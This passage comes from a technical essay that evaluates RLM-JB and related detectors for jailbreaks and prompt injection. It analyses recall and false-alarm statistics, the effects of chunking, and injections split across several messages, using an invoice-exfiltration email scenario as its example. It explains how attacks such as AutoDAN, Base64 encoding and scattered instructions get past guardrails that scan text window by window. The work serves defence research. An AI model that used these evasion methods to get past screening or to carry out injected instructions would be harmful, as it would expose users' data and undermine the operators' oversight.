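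Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM's fixed procedure with the free version on four benchmarks, using nine open models. The fixed procedure was about three to six times faster and scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons: all 12 with weak models, 11 of 12 with medium ones, but only 6 of 12 with strong ones. The free version did best on questions about code repositories, where strong models could split files by function or return to something they had already read. The fixed procedure's advantage may therefore shrink further with current models, which are much better at writing code.

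Fixed rules can also guarantee that a detector checks every passage. On research questions, Zhang and colleagues saw root models use prior knowledge to narrow down which passages to read. This saves money in a search, but in a security check it leaves some passages unread.

Silverfort describes a similar shortcut for RLM-JB, although the appendix doesn't include it. The detector would look for signals that take little compute to find, such as signs of encoding or attempts to override instructions, and send only a small subset of chunks for closer screening. The camouflaged invoice request has none of these signals, so the detector would probably skip it. Skipping chunks is hard to reconcile with Silverfort's view that chunking is "the security control" because it forces the detector to cover the whole text.

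λ-RLM sends any text that fits in the model's context window to the model whole. For detection, the limit probably needs to be smaller than the context window because of dilution, and based on tests of the model the detector uses.

### Linking evidence across chunks

The main text and the appendix differ most on attacks spread over several chunks. In the main text's example, one chunk contains a command to ignore the model's instructions and another contains the harmful request. RLM-JB is supposed to link the two as parts of a single attack. Silverfort also describes tracking the order of chunks and the dependencies between them.

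The appendix contains only the rule that one malicious chunk is enough to flag the whole input. That rule handles the main text's example, because a worker would probably flag the first chunk on its own, but it fails against a true split payload. For example, one message in the supplier thread might introduce a new name for an outside address, and a later message might ask for the invoices to be sent to that name. Each worker could reasonably label its chunk safe, so m would be zero and the thread would pass.

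The detector also discards the information it would need to find the connection. It keeps attack types only from malicious chunks, so a worker's findings about a safe chunk don't affect the final verdict. Any fix therefore has to start with the workers, which should report facts about every chunk, such as any requests it contains, the names or addresses it introduces, and whether it refers to another message.

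A model could then read all these notes together. Zhang and colleagues suggest this approach in the instructions for their root model, which can question a model about each chunk, save the answers, and send them all to a model for a conclusion. For the supplier thread, 28 notes of 50 words would total 1,400 words, which a capable model should handle easily. This adds only one call, but the model can connect only details that the workers wrote down.

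Comparing the chunks directly would avoid this loss, but 28 chunks make 378 pairs, each needing a call. For OOLONG-Pairs, Roy and colleagues use a method that needs fewer calls, in which a model labels each piece of the text and ordinary code forms the pairs from the labels. This raised the average score across the nine models from 17.1 with the free RLM to 45.7, the largest gain on any of their four benchmarks.

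A detector could work in a similar way. Workers would mark the chunks that introduce a name or address and the chunks that request an action. Code would pair each chunk of the first kind with each chunk of the second, and a model would check each pair. Three chunks of the first kind and four of the second would require 12 extra calls instead of 378.

This is harder in security than on the benchmark, where the designers know the categories in advance. An attacker can split an instruction in a way the labels don't cover, or into three parts when the detector compares only two. Sending all the notes to one model is more flexible, so it is probably the better first fix. Operators could then add paired checks for the kinds of split they already know about.

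## How strong is the evidence for recursive screening?

Shavit tested RLM-JB on 400 AutoDAN-style attacks and 200 harmless prompts, and repeated the test with three different models doing the screening. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Screening model | Attacks caught, of 400 | Recall (95% interval) | False alarms, of 200 | False positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
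| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370 | 92.5% (89.5–94.7%) | 0 | 0% (0–1.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 388 | 97.0% (94.8–98.3%) | 1 | 0.5% (0.1–2.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 392 | 98.0% (96.1–99.0%) | 4 | 2.0% (0.8–5.0%) |

Each interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The intervals use Wilson's method, except the one for DeepSeek's zero, which is a one-sided bound. DeepSeek raised no false alarms on 200 safe prompts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of safe prompts would do the same about one time in twenty, so DeepSeek's true false-alarm rate may not be zero.

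The sample is large enough to show that recall on attacks like these is high, but too small to rank GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which were four attacks apart. Shavit sees a trade-off in which the models that catch more attacks also flag more safe prompts, but the evidence that they flag more safe prompts is weak. If DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 had the same false positive rate, chance would produce a split as uneven as zero and four false positives about 12% of the time.

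### The baseline figures

The case for recursion depends mostly on one comparison, between GPT-5.2 with RLM-JB and GPT-5.2 on its own. For GPT-5.2 alone, Shavit's results table gives a recall of 59.57%, a precision of 100%, a false positive rate of 1.67% and an F1 of 69.71%. Simple arithmetic shows that these four numbers can't all describe the same test:

- A precision of 100% means that the model raised no false alarms, so the false positive rate should be 0%, not 1.67%.
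- A recall of 59.57% and a precision of 100% give an F1 of 2 × 0.5957 / 1.5957, or 74.7%, not 69.71%.
- 59.57% of 400 attacks is 238.28 attacks, and 1.67% of 200 safe prompts is 3.34 prompts. The smallest samples that would give these percentages are 47 attacks, with 28 caught, and 60 safe prompts, with one flagged.

Silverfort's *Introducing RLM-JB* gives a different baseline, with no false positives and a recall of 53.50%, which equals 214 of 400 attacks. These figures imply a precision of 100% and an F1 of 69.71%, which match Shavit's table. The table therefore seems to mix two runs, with precision and F1 from the full test and the other two figures from a different sample. This inference rests only on the arithmetic.

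The apparent mix-up understates RLM-JB's gain in recall, which is 44.5 percentage points against Silverfort's baseline instead of 38.4. RLM-JB caught 178 more attacks than GPT-5.2 alone, a difference too large to be explained by chance, and raised four more false alarms. But an error in the paper's most important comparison is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

A more serious problem is that the baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. Silverfort gave GPT-5.2 a short prompt that told it to look for jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and malicious intent, and to answer in one word. The prompt didn't mention fictional framing or encoded text, and the one-word format kept the model from writing out an analysis. RLM-JB's workers, by contrast, name the type of attack and explain their verdict.

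Shi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 that prompt wording can greatly affect results in this kind of test. Their single-pass check with GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5.2, caught almost all of AgentDojo's standard injections. Those attacks were different from Shavit's, but the result shows that a well-prompted single pass can catch so many attacks that chunking could add very little. A fairer baseline would give GPT-5.2 the whole text and the same instructions as the workers.

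### What the 400 attacks test

Silverfort describes the attacks as "AutoDAN-derived", with transformations that include role-play, added filler and Base64. The example it prints looks like a filled-in template: a paragraph about writing a novel, then a harmful request, then a paragraph stressing that everything is fiction. The prompt has fewer than 70 words, so the difficulty of detecting it comes from the story rather than the length.

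This layout suits RLM-JB unusually well because the request has its own paragraph. The detector splits text at blank lines, so a worker could read the request without the story around it. But the detector also discards paragraphs below a minimum length, and the request is only about 80 characters long. If it is discarded, the workers would have to detect the attack from the story alone. Real attacks don't have to put the request in a separate paragraph.

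AutoDAN prompts are also similar in content. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardrailAgent* that they look different but keep conveying the same role-play instruction. Testing 400 of them therefore provides less information than testing 400 unrelated attacks. The confidence intervals above apply to more prompts of the same kind and are much too narrow for jailbreaks in general.

Chang and colleagues also tested two single-pass detectors on several kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the share that each detector flagged, with a range where the result varied with the model under attack. For Llama Guard 4, a catch counts whether it flagged the prompt or the model's reply:

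| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.9–72.5% |
| AIM (a fixed role-play prompt) | 100% | 49.0% |
| Base64 | 0% | 100% |
| GCG | 18.1–60.0% | 61.9–76.2% |
| PAIR (a model keeps rewriting the prompt) | 32.5–34.4% | 48.7–66.9% |
| WildJailbreak (a public jailbreak collection) | 43.8% | 54.0% |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier, caught every AutoDAN prompt and wrongly flagged only 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, so a detector doesn't need recursion or a large model to score well on AutoDAN. Shavit's set is probably harder, since it includes diluted and encoded versions, and GPT-5.2 missed almost half of it. But Prompt Guard caught none of the Base64 attacks and only about a third of the PAIR attacks, so a high score on one family of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch others.

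Defences that work by other means show the same pattern. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 jailbreak defences against nine attacks, using 50 harmful requests. One defence, which shows the model examples of refusals, reduced the success rate of three attacks to zero, but AutoDAN still succeeded against it 66% of the time. They conclude that robustness to one technique is little evidence of robustness to others.

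### Injections in tool results

The subtitle of Shavit's paper calls RLM-JB "a procedural defense for tool-augmented agents", but the main test used only jailbreak prompts. Shavit leaves indirect injection and manipulated tool output to future work, so the 98% recall does not estimate how often RLM-JB would catch the invoice message.

Detectors can do much worse on tool output than on the usual test texts, even when both contain injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier trained to ignore trigger words. PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, a public benchmark of injected documents. At the same false alarm rate, it missed almost every injection in the format that an agent's detector actually receives, where software has packed the tool's answer into structured data. RLM-JB may cope better with the change of format because it uses large general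 models that nobody trained to detect injections on BIPIA-style examples, but this would need to be tested.

The second test in the RLM-JB work comes closer to injections. Silverfort tested RLM-JB on texts from InjectPrompt, a website that catalogues injection payloads, and on several variations of them. It reports that RLM-JB detected all of them with no false positives, but not how many there were. The number matters because a perfect score on 20 independent attacks is compatible with a true recall of 86%, while one on 100 would put it above 97%. Variations on the same text also provide less evidence than separate attacks.

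*LongPIBench*, published six months after Shavit's paper, is a suitable test for RLM-JB. Its four test suites and eight datasets place injections at the beginning, middle or end of long documents. They would test the detector on the problem chunking is meant to solve, with the kind of attack agents face.

### Safe prompts that were too easy

Silverfort acknowledges that a language model wrote the 200 safe prompts, and suspects that the false positive rate would be higher in real use. It also tried borderline texts, such as a blog post that explains prompt injection, but left them out of the published rate. Texts like these are the most likely to cause false alarms, and a company's mailbox may contain many of them, such as security newsletters and phishing warnings from the IT department.

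The choice of safe prompts can completely change a detector's false positive rate. Chang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.6% for Prompt Guard on prompts written by ChatGPT. Mia and colleagues ran it on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that often sound dangerous, and it rejected all of them. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but the gap is far larger than any difference in Shavit's table. *Confidently Wrong* and *InjecGuard* found similar but smaller effects.

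*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) also found that judging a detector for email agents requires harmless messages chosen to resemble attacks. For the office assistant, these could include genuine requests from suppliers to send documents to a new address. RLM-JB's workers don't know the user's task, so they might flag many of these requests.

GPT-5.2's precision of 98.99% (392 of 396 flagged prompts) also depends on the test set, in which two-thirds of the inputs were attacks.

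### Which part earned the gain?

RLM-JB differs from the one-word baseline in several ways at once. The usual way to separate their effects is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and repeat the test. Shavit didn't do this, so nobody can tell how much of the 44.5-point gain comes from chunking, let alone from recursion. Each difference would need its own control:

| Difference from the baseline | How it could raise recall | Control |
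|---|---|---|
| Base64 decoding | The model reads plain text | Give GPT-5.2 alone the decoded text |
| Fuller verdicts | The worker has to name and explain the attack | Use the worker's instructions on the whole text |
| Chunking | The request loses its filler or story | Give the worker the whole text instead of chunks |
| Several verdicts per input | One "malicious" is enough | Ask about the whole text equally often |
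| Override rules | They flag weapon-related and encoded text that workers passed | Switch the rules off |
| Code from the root model | It might adapt to the input | Replace it with fixed code |

The fourth control is easy to overlook. GPT-5.2 alone caught 53.5% of the attacks. If a detector asked it about each attack five times, and every answer were an independent draw with the same chance of success, at least one answer would be "malicious" in

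1 − (1 − 0.535)⁵ = 97.8%

of cases. That is almost exactly RLM-JB's recall, without any chunking. The calculation greatly overstates what repetition can do, because a model that misreads a text once will often misread it again. Still, an experiment that compares one call with many needs to rule this out.

The override rules also need a separate check. One looks for indirect weapon instructions, and Silverfort's examples of the prompts it tried include a story about assembling a weapon. If Shavit wrote the rule after seeing prompts from the test set, part of the recall comes from knowing the test. Testing on new attacks collected after the rules were final would remove this doubt. Separate results for role-play, filler and Base64 would also help, and should need no new model calls if Shavit kept the individual verdicts.

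Chunking is the possible explanation best supported by other research, since Chen and colleagues found that it restored much of their guardrails' recall on long texts. But their inputs ran to tens of thousands of words, and Silverfort's template has fewer than 70. For a prompt that short, any benefit from chunking would have to come from separating the request from the story around it. The root model's code is the least likely source of the gain, because it determines so little.

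Detectors with several stages can report this kind of detail. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents* models an attack as a chain of stages, from the agent retrieving the malicious email to the tool call the attacker wants. In its ablations, the largest improvements came from checking whether the proposed action fitted the context and from using only the stages that the detector could model reliably. The second finding is a caution for RLM-JB because it suggests that removing a stage can improve a pipeline.

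### Comparisons with other detectors

Shavit also compares RLM-JB with published results for three other detectors: IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard 2, and JBShield. Those results come from other datasets, so a higher score for RLM-JB may only mean that its test was easier. For example, the choice of test decides whether Prompt Guard or Llama Guard 4 looks better. Prompt Guard is clearly better on AutoDAN prompts but useless on Base64.

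The choice of rival detectors also makes the comparison less informative. Llama Guard 2 dates from 2024, and Meta had released Llama Guard 4 by the time Shavit's paper appeared. JBShield's results vary widely between studies. It did rather poorly in Farzam and colleagues' tests, but in Mia and colleagues' experiments it held the average success rate of nine attacks to 3.56%, compared with 34% for an undefended agent. Those experiments measured whether the model gave harmful help, not whether the detector labelled the prompt correctly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) showed that attacks designed around JBShield's detection rule can defeat it, so outperforming JBShield is weak evidence that a detector is secure.

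A fair comparison would run each detector on the same 600 prompts, with thresholds set to give the same false positive rate. This would require few resources by the standards of the field. The table of results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 shows that Shavit already had the prompts and software to do most of it.

### Replications and related detectors

Silverfort has published RLM-JB's code, but no independent replication of the results seems to have appeared by December 2026. The general method has had more attention. Wang's reproduction, for example, found that adding a second level of recursion led models to make redundant calls and stray from the required answer format. This is a reason to keep a detector's recursion shallow, but it isn't evidence of how well recursive screening detects jailbreaks.

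A replication today should also use newer models, as all three in Shavit's test are out of date. Newer models would probably catch more attacks both with and without RLM-JB, so the gain from using it could shrink even if the detector improved. The two larger Gemini models in Kramár and colleagues' tests lost no recall on very long prompts, which leaves less for chunking to fix.

No later detector appears to build directly on RLM-JB. The closest recent relative is GuardrailAgent, from November 2026, which also treats detection as a procedure with several model calls but doesn't cut the text into chunks. It works as follows:

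1. It compares the prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and blocks close matches.
2. It compares the remaining prompts with summaries of attack strategies, which it collects from research papers.
3. If the prompt passes, the protected model answers. GuardrailAgent lets refusals through and compares other replies with a store of replies to successful jailbreaks.
4. When the reply check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the prompt becomes a candidate for the store of known jailbreaks.

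Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on more than 1,400 attacks of at least ten types and on 1,000 harmless prompts, some of which used innocent role-play. With GPT-4.1-mini running the checks, it flagged 93.1% of the attacks from the prompt alone and 93.9% when it also checked the reply. Its false positive rate was 1.6%. These detection rates are lower than RLM-JB's best recall, but they are better evidence because the attacks were much more varied. GuardrailAgent caught every AutoDAN prompt but only 70% to 77% of the PAIR prompts, so RLM-JB's 98% might have been lower if Shavit's test had included PAIR.

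The reply check contributed little, adding only 0.8 percentage points to overall detection. In a harder test that used only jailbreaks that had worked on the protected model, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the reply check caught fewer than one in six of the jailbreaks it missed. The choice of model mattered more. Overall detection fell from 93.9% to 87.8% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini.

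The feedback loop worked best on repetitive attacks. When GuardrailAgent started with empty stores and learned only from the attacks it missed, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned to detect AutoDAN from a handful of examples but did much worse on PAIR, whose prompts vary more. This is further evidence that AutoDAN is easy to detect, even though it was the most successful attack against Mia and colleagues' undefended agent.

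An earlier multi-step detector has a reporting problem similar to RLM-JB's. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compares a prompt's activations with those of past attacks to reach a first verdict. One model then drafts a reply, and another checks whether the reply and the verdict make sense. The abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, but the list of contributions gives an average of 85% across five models and six attacks. The higher figure may describe a favourable subset, but someone who reads only the abstract would expect about one error in 50 instead of one in seven.

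For injections, the most relevant work on checking text in pieces is older than RLM-JB. *PromptLocate* (2025) tries to find exactly where an injection is in data that contains one. It cuts the data into segments and checks groups of them with a version of DataSentinel, because a segment that holds only part of an instruction may look harmless on its own. Its tests covered eleven datasets, eight existing attacks and eight more designed to evade its individual steps. It located injections accurately even when DataSentinel missed some of the contaminated segments. This is evidence that checking pieces together can recover what separate checks miss. Shavit's main text attributes this ability to RLM-JB, but the appendix leaves it out.

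## What does splitting the text gain and lose?

Splitting a text counters dilution because the malicious part makes up much more of a short chunk than of the whole. Suppose the supplier thread and its attachments run to 400,000 characters, roughly 65,000 words, and one 300-character passage asks for the invoices. That passage is 0.075% of the text but 25% of a 1,200-character chunk that contains it. But the detector then has to make hundreds of separate judgements, each based on one chunk rather than the whole thread, and any of them can be wrong.

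### How much detection comes back

Chen and colleagues tested chunking without RLM-JB's other components, including the root model and decoding, so their results help show the effect of chunking itself. Their method cuts a text into non-overlapping blocks of W words, has a guardrail judge each block, and labels the text unsafe if any block is unsafe.

Their headline figures come from a version that adapts to the input. The guardrail first reads the whole text, and an unsafe verdict at that stage is final. Otherwise, the software looks up which block size worked best for texts of that length in earlier tests (64, 128, 256 or 512 words, or no splitting at all) and checks the blocks. Averaged over six guardrails, the results were:

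| Test set | Measure | Whole text only | With chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongGuard's own benchmark | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | Recall | 73.6% | 100% |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| Long model answers, first set | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Long model answers, second set | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% |

On LongGuard's own benchmark, F1 without chunking fell from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768 words. With chunking, it fell only from 85.0% to 79.4%. Averaged over the five test sets, the guardrails scored 61.8% without chunking, 82.2% with one fixed setting and 83.6% with the adaptive version, so nearly all of the gain came from splitting the text rather than from choosing the block size.

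The perfect score on many-shot jailbreaks is less impressive than it looks. These prompts contain many harmful examples, so the guardrail has many blocks in which it could detect one. One guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, also lowered the whole-text average because 88.1% of its answers were unreadable. The other five averaged 86.2% on whole texts. Neither attack set contains any safe texts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

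Guardrails that already did well on long texts gained almost nothing from chunking. Across the five test sets, Qwen3Guard improved by only 1.8 points and PolyGuard got 0.1 points worse, while two of Nvidia's Nemotron guardrails improved by 40 points and Llama Guard 3 by 26. An operator should therefore measure how much recall a detector loses on long inputs before paying for hundreds of calls. The larger Gemini models described earlier lost none, so chunking might do little for them, at least on openly harmful requests.

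### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a safe chunk with probability p, and its errors on different chunks are independent. A safe document passes only if all of its k chunks pass, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of a false alarm on the document is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Splitting the 400,000-character thread into 1,200-character blocks gives 334 chunks. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of safe chunks, it would flag 28% of safe threads of this length, even though that error rate would be excellent for a detector that reads one email at a time. At 1% per chunk, it would flag 97% of safe threads.

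To hold the document's false positive rate to a target α, the operator can solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

For a target of 2% and 334 chunks, p has to be about 0.006%, or one false alarm in 16,500 safe chunks. To be 95% confident that a detector's true rate is this low, an operator would have to test it on about 50,000 safe chunks and get no false alarms, whereas Shavit used 200 safe prompts.

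The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is a simplification. When they cluster in one document, they do less damage than the formula predicts, because the operator loses only one document even if a long security newsletter triggers ten false alarms. The 0.006% target is safe even if the errors are related, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed k × p.

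*Defusing Explosive Prompts* provides data for checking the formula. Its small detector scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags a document if any window scores above 0.5. The prediction below takes the error rate on the shortest documents, about 3.3% per window, and assumes independence:

| Length of harmless document | Windows | Predicted false alarms | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
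| 20 words | 2 | (basis of the prediction) | 6.4% |
| 100 words | 18 | 45% | 31% |
| 500 words | 98 | 96% | 86% |
| 2,000 words | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The errors cluster, but not enough to help much. The detector flagged most harmless documents once they reached 500 words, as many ordinary emails do.

False alarms grew more slowly in Chen and colleagues' tests, though they still reached levels that no mailbox could tolerate. These are averages for the six guardrails with fixed block sizes:

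| Length of text | False positive rate, 64-word blocks | False positive rate, 512-word blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4 blocks) | 14.2% (1 block) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64 blocks) | 22.2% (8 blocks) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512 blocks) | 34.9% (64 blocks) |

The starting rates are high partly because some of the safe samples come from benchmarks of harmless questions that sound dangerous. But the filler around those samples was unusually easy because the researchers had filtered it with guardrails. Real attachments aren't filtered this way, so false alarms could grow faster in a mailbox.

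Based on the table, fairly large blocks also seem to be the better choice. For texts of 32,768 words, 64-word and 512-word blocks gave almost the same F1 (76.1% and 77.5%), but the 64-word blocks caused more than twice as many false alarms. For texts of 256 words, not splitting gave a better F1 than any fixed block size.

F1 understates the increase in false positives. The adaptive version raised the false positive rate on LongGuard's benchmark from 16.9% to 29.4%, but precision fell only from 82.4% to 80.3% because 58% of the samples were harmful. In a mailbox where attacks are rare, nearly every flagged thread would be a false alarm.

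The evidence is less encouraging for injected instructions. *LongPIBench* tested nine detectors on long documents, using injections that pretend to come from someone in authority. On whole email threads, Protect AI's classifier raised no false alarms but missed every injection. DataSentinel missed only 14% of injections but flagged 77% of clean threads. *LongPIBench* then split the documents into segments and counted a document as flagged if any segment was flagged. Smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well. Splitting the text can't make up for a detector's poor performance on short pieces of the same material.

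### Setting the threshold for the whole document

If a detector gives scores, its operator can partly address the false alarms that add up across chunks. The operator can collect harmless documents, record the highest chunk score in each, and set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of those documents exceed it. This controls the false-alarm rate per document without assuming that errors on different chunks are independent.

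*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests this approach on web pages. A small language model scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and the highest score becomes the page's score. The researchers set the page-score threshold on separate pages from the training data. On raw HTML, the detector reached an F1 of 98.2% with a false positive rate of 0.83%. On two simplified versions of the same pages, F1 was 90.6% and 90.4%, with false positive rates of 0.88% and 1.24%. So taking the highest of many scores need not produce many false alarms.

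The threshold has to suit the length of the documents, though. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on 100-word pieces of email. It worked tolerably on other kinds of text cut to the same length, with false alarm rates of 3.6% to 8.5%. On full-length documents, it flagged 46% of harmless Wikipedia articles and 84% of harmless government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows each. An operator would need separate thresholds for short emails, long threads and book-length attachments, each based on enough harmless examples.

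A higher threshold also misses more weak signals. In the same study, a threshold low enough to catch every attack would have flagged 0.2% of harmless 20-word documents but 29.6% of harmless 2,000-word ones. The attacks still stood out on average, but longer documents contain more harmless windows that might score as high as the least obvious attacks.

RLM-JB can't currently use this fix, because it ignores its workers' confidence when it decides the label. The aggregation step could compare the highest confidence with a threshold based on length, but this would only help if workers are right more often when their confidence is higher. In Pai's tests of camouflaged instructions, a language model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right, so an operator would need to test the workers' confidence first.

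Ronchetti tried a different correction, averaging the two highest window scores so that one unusually high score counts for less. On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this scored 0.828, compared with 0.815 for using the single highest window (0.5 is guessing). The improvement is small, and the test favoured averaging because the harmful subject ran through the whole prompt and could raise several windows' scores at once. A single injected sentence may raise only one window's score, and averaging that with a harmless window's score would make the injection harder to catch.

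### When no chunk is malicious

Better thresholds do nothing for a split payload, whose parts look harmless on their own. The proof takes two lines:

1. The "any" rule returns "malicious" only if at least one chunk has the verdict "malicious".
2. If every chunk is harmless on its own and the worker judges each one correctly, no chunk has that verdict, so the rule returns "safe".

The worker judges each part correctly, but the final verdict is still wrong. A more accurate worker makes this error more likely, because it is less likely to flag a part by accident.

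In the earlier example, one message in the supplier thread introduces a new name for an outside address, and a later one asks for the invoices to be sent to that name. Only someone who reads both messages can tell that the invoices would go to the outside address.

Overlapping chunks help only when a cut would otherwise separate neighbouring text. If two messages together span more than 1,200 characters, no 1,200-character chunk can contain both in full, however much the chunks overlap. Longer chunks can cover wider gaps between messages, but they bring back dilution, and the gap could be 300,000 characters.

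Agents can act on an instruction even when its parts are scattered. In *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026), scattered instructions succeeded in 61.4% of attempts on average across seven agent models, compared with 32.8% for the strongest attack that kept the instruction whole. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that scattered instructions got past guardrails that scan a text window by window, even when the windows overlapped.

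According to Shavit's abstract, RLM-JB recovers split payloads, but the appendix includes no step for recovering them, and the paper reports no separate result for such attacks.

Ronchetti saw a similar loss on a harmless task, checking whether an answer agrees with a long source passage. Reading the model's activations every 256 tokens, rather than only at the end, lowered the score on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came last, so the earlier readings could not reflect it. Both scores are close to guessing and their margins of error overlap, but the drop is consistent with the argument.

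### Ways to combine the evidence

Any remedy has to bring the separated parts back together somewhere. The options differ greatly in how many model calls they need for 334 chunks:

| Method | Model calls | What can still get through | Tested as a detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any" rule alone | 334 | Every true split payload | Yes, by Chen and colleagues and in *LongPIBench* |
| "Any" rule plus one reading of the whole text | 335 | Parts too diluted to notice | Yes, by Chen and colleagues, but not on split payloads |
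| Adding up weak scores from neighbouring chunks | 334 | Parts that are far apart or raise no suspicion | In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues |
| Checking every pair of chunks | 55,611 | Payloads in three or more parts | No known test |
| Collecting suspicious sentences for one joint reading | 335 | Parts that no worker collects | Only in related forms |
| Passing notes from chunk to chunk | 334, one after another | Details that drop out of the notes | No known test |

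Reading the whole text as well as the chunks is the addition that takes the least extra work, and Chen and colleagues' adaptive version already does it. In their tests it raised the average score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but those tests used complete harmful passages, which chunking handles well. Reading the whole text should help most when a payload is split across chunks. It requires a model that keeps its recall on long inputs, which rules out most of the small guardrails in their study.

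Adding up weak scores requires no extra calls, but it assumes that each part of the attack looks at least slightly suspicious and that the parts are close together. A message that only introduces a name for an address may score no higher than the rest of the thread. Harmless chunks also have small scores that add up, so the method needs its own threshold to limit false alarms.

### Checking every pair

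A set of k chunks contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 334 chunks give 334 × 333 / 2 = 55,611. This pairwise problem resembles OOLONG-Pairs, the benchmark on which recursion helped most. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 with deeper recursion beat every other method on it, including the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode, by a large margin.

That is the best available reason to expect recursion to help against split payloads, but detecting them is harder than the benchmark task in at least two ways. The benchmark's questions specify which properties a pair must have, while a detector has to recognise a dangerous combination that nobody has described to it. The benchmark's lines also weren't written to look unrelated.

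Checking pairs increases false alarms as well as the number of calls. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.006% of harmless pairs, the rate that kept 334 single chunks within the 2% target, it would flag about 96% of harmless documents. To stay within 2%, it could wrongly flag only about one in 2.8 million harmless pairs. An attacker who used three parts would force the detector to check more than six million combinations.

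The labelled pairs described earlier would reduce the number of calls. A variant that relies less on labels pairs each chunk that requests an action with every other chunk. If the workers found ten such requests, this would take 3,330 calls. Ronchetti did something similar for a different purpose, attaching the question and answer to every chunk of the source passage. The text encoder still did no better than guessing, but it had also failed on short passages, so the result is weak evidence about the arrangement. The variant that pairs requests with other chunks would work for the invoice request if a worker noticed the request and the definition of the outside address was in a single chunk.

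### Passing notes along

A detector can also read the chunks in order and carry a short record forward. For chunk Cᵢ, the worker receives the notes nᵢ₋₁ from the chunks before it and returns a verdict and updated notes:

(yᵢ, nᵢ) = worker(Cᵢ, nᵢ₋₁)

When the worker reaches the request for the invoices, it could already have a note that an earlier message gave a new name to an outside address. Passing notes takes the same number of calls as ordinary chunking, but each call has to wait for the one before it. Seven workers in parallel could check 334 chunks in about 48 rounds, whereas passing notes takes 334 rounds.

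The worker also has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. A thread may mention dozens of addresses, and if the notes have to stay short, one from chunk 5 could be gone by chunk 300. Reading the chunks again with the finished notes would help but double the calls. Mistakes in the notes also affect later workers. If one worker wrongly notes that a sender looks suspicious, every later worker reads that sender's messages with the same suspicion, so the false alarms are no longer independent and may become more common.

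### Reading the collected sentences together

Joint reading works like the shared notes suggested earlier for RLM-JB, except that each worker copies out sentences that resemble instructions instead of describing its chunk. The workers can still run in parallel, and one more call examines everything they copied. If each chunk contributed 25 words, the collection would have about 8,350 words. Two 25-word parts of a payload would make up 0.6% of it, compared with less than 0.1% of the thread. This reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it, so the final reader should be a model that handles several thousand words well.

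Workers that collect only instructions would miss half of the invoice example, because the message that introduces the new name just states a fact. They should also copy out relevant facts, and keep the order and sender of each sentence, since it matters whether the address came from the supplier or a stranger. Collecting more makes the workers less likely to miss a part, but it also brings the final reading closer to rereading the whole thread.

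Two methods described earlier come close to this: Wang, Geng and colleagues' selection of the three most influential passages, and PromptLocate's checks on groups of segments. In *LongPIBench*, DataSentinel flagged contaminated documents, PromptLocate found the injected text, and the software removed it. Attack success fell from 97% to 45% on email threads and from 100% to 32% on résumés. That was one of the better results among the defences tested, but the attacks used complete instructions, which are easier to find than scattered ones.

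A model that sees all the parts of a harmful request together may still fail to recognise the harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models harmful requests that were either stated outright or left for the model to piece together. In contexts of 64,000 tokens, the models stayed safe on 95% of the explicit requests, but on only 40% to 45% of those they had to piece together. Removing the long surrounding text raised that rate to only 52% to 60%. The models could reconstruct harmless objectives from similar parts with high accuracy, so their main weakness seems to be in judging whether the reconstructed request is harmful.

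Those models were answering a neutral question, and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. A detector's final call could tell the model to look for one by writing out what an agent would do if it followed all the collected sentences, then judging that action against the user's task. More reasoning also made the models in Fu and colleagues' tests refuse more often, although some unsafe answers remained. A joint reading takes a single call, so an operator can use a strong model and give it plenty of time to reason, which would be far too expensive for 55,611 pairs.

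## What can be checked besides the text?

An attacker can word an instruction so that no detector flags it, but to steal invoices, for example, he still has to get the agent to send an email to an outside address. Several defences therefore examine the agent's behaviour instead of the attacker's wording. They test what a text makes a model do, or check what prompted a proposed action. Others limit what the attacker's text can reach, so they can work even if nobody notices the attack.

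### Passing on only what the task needs

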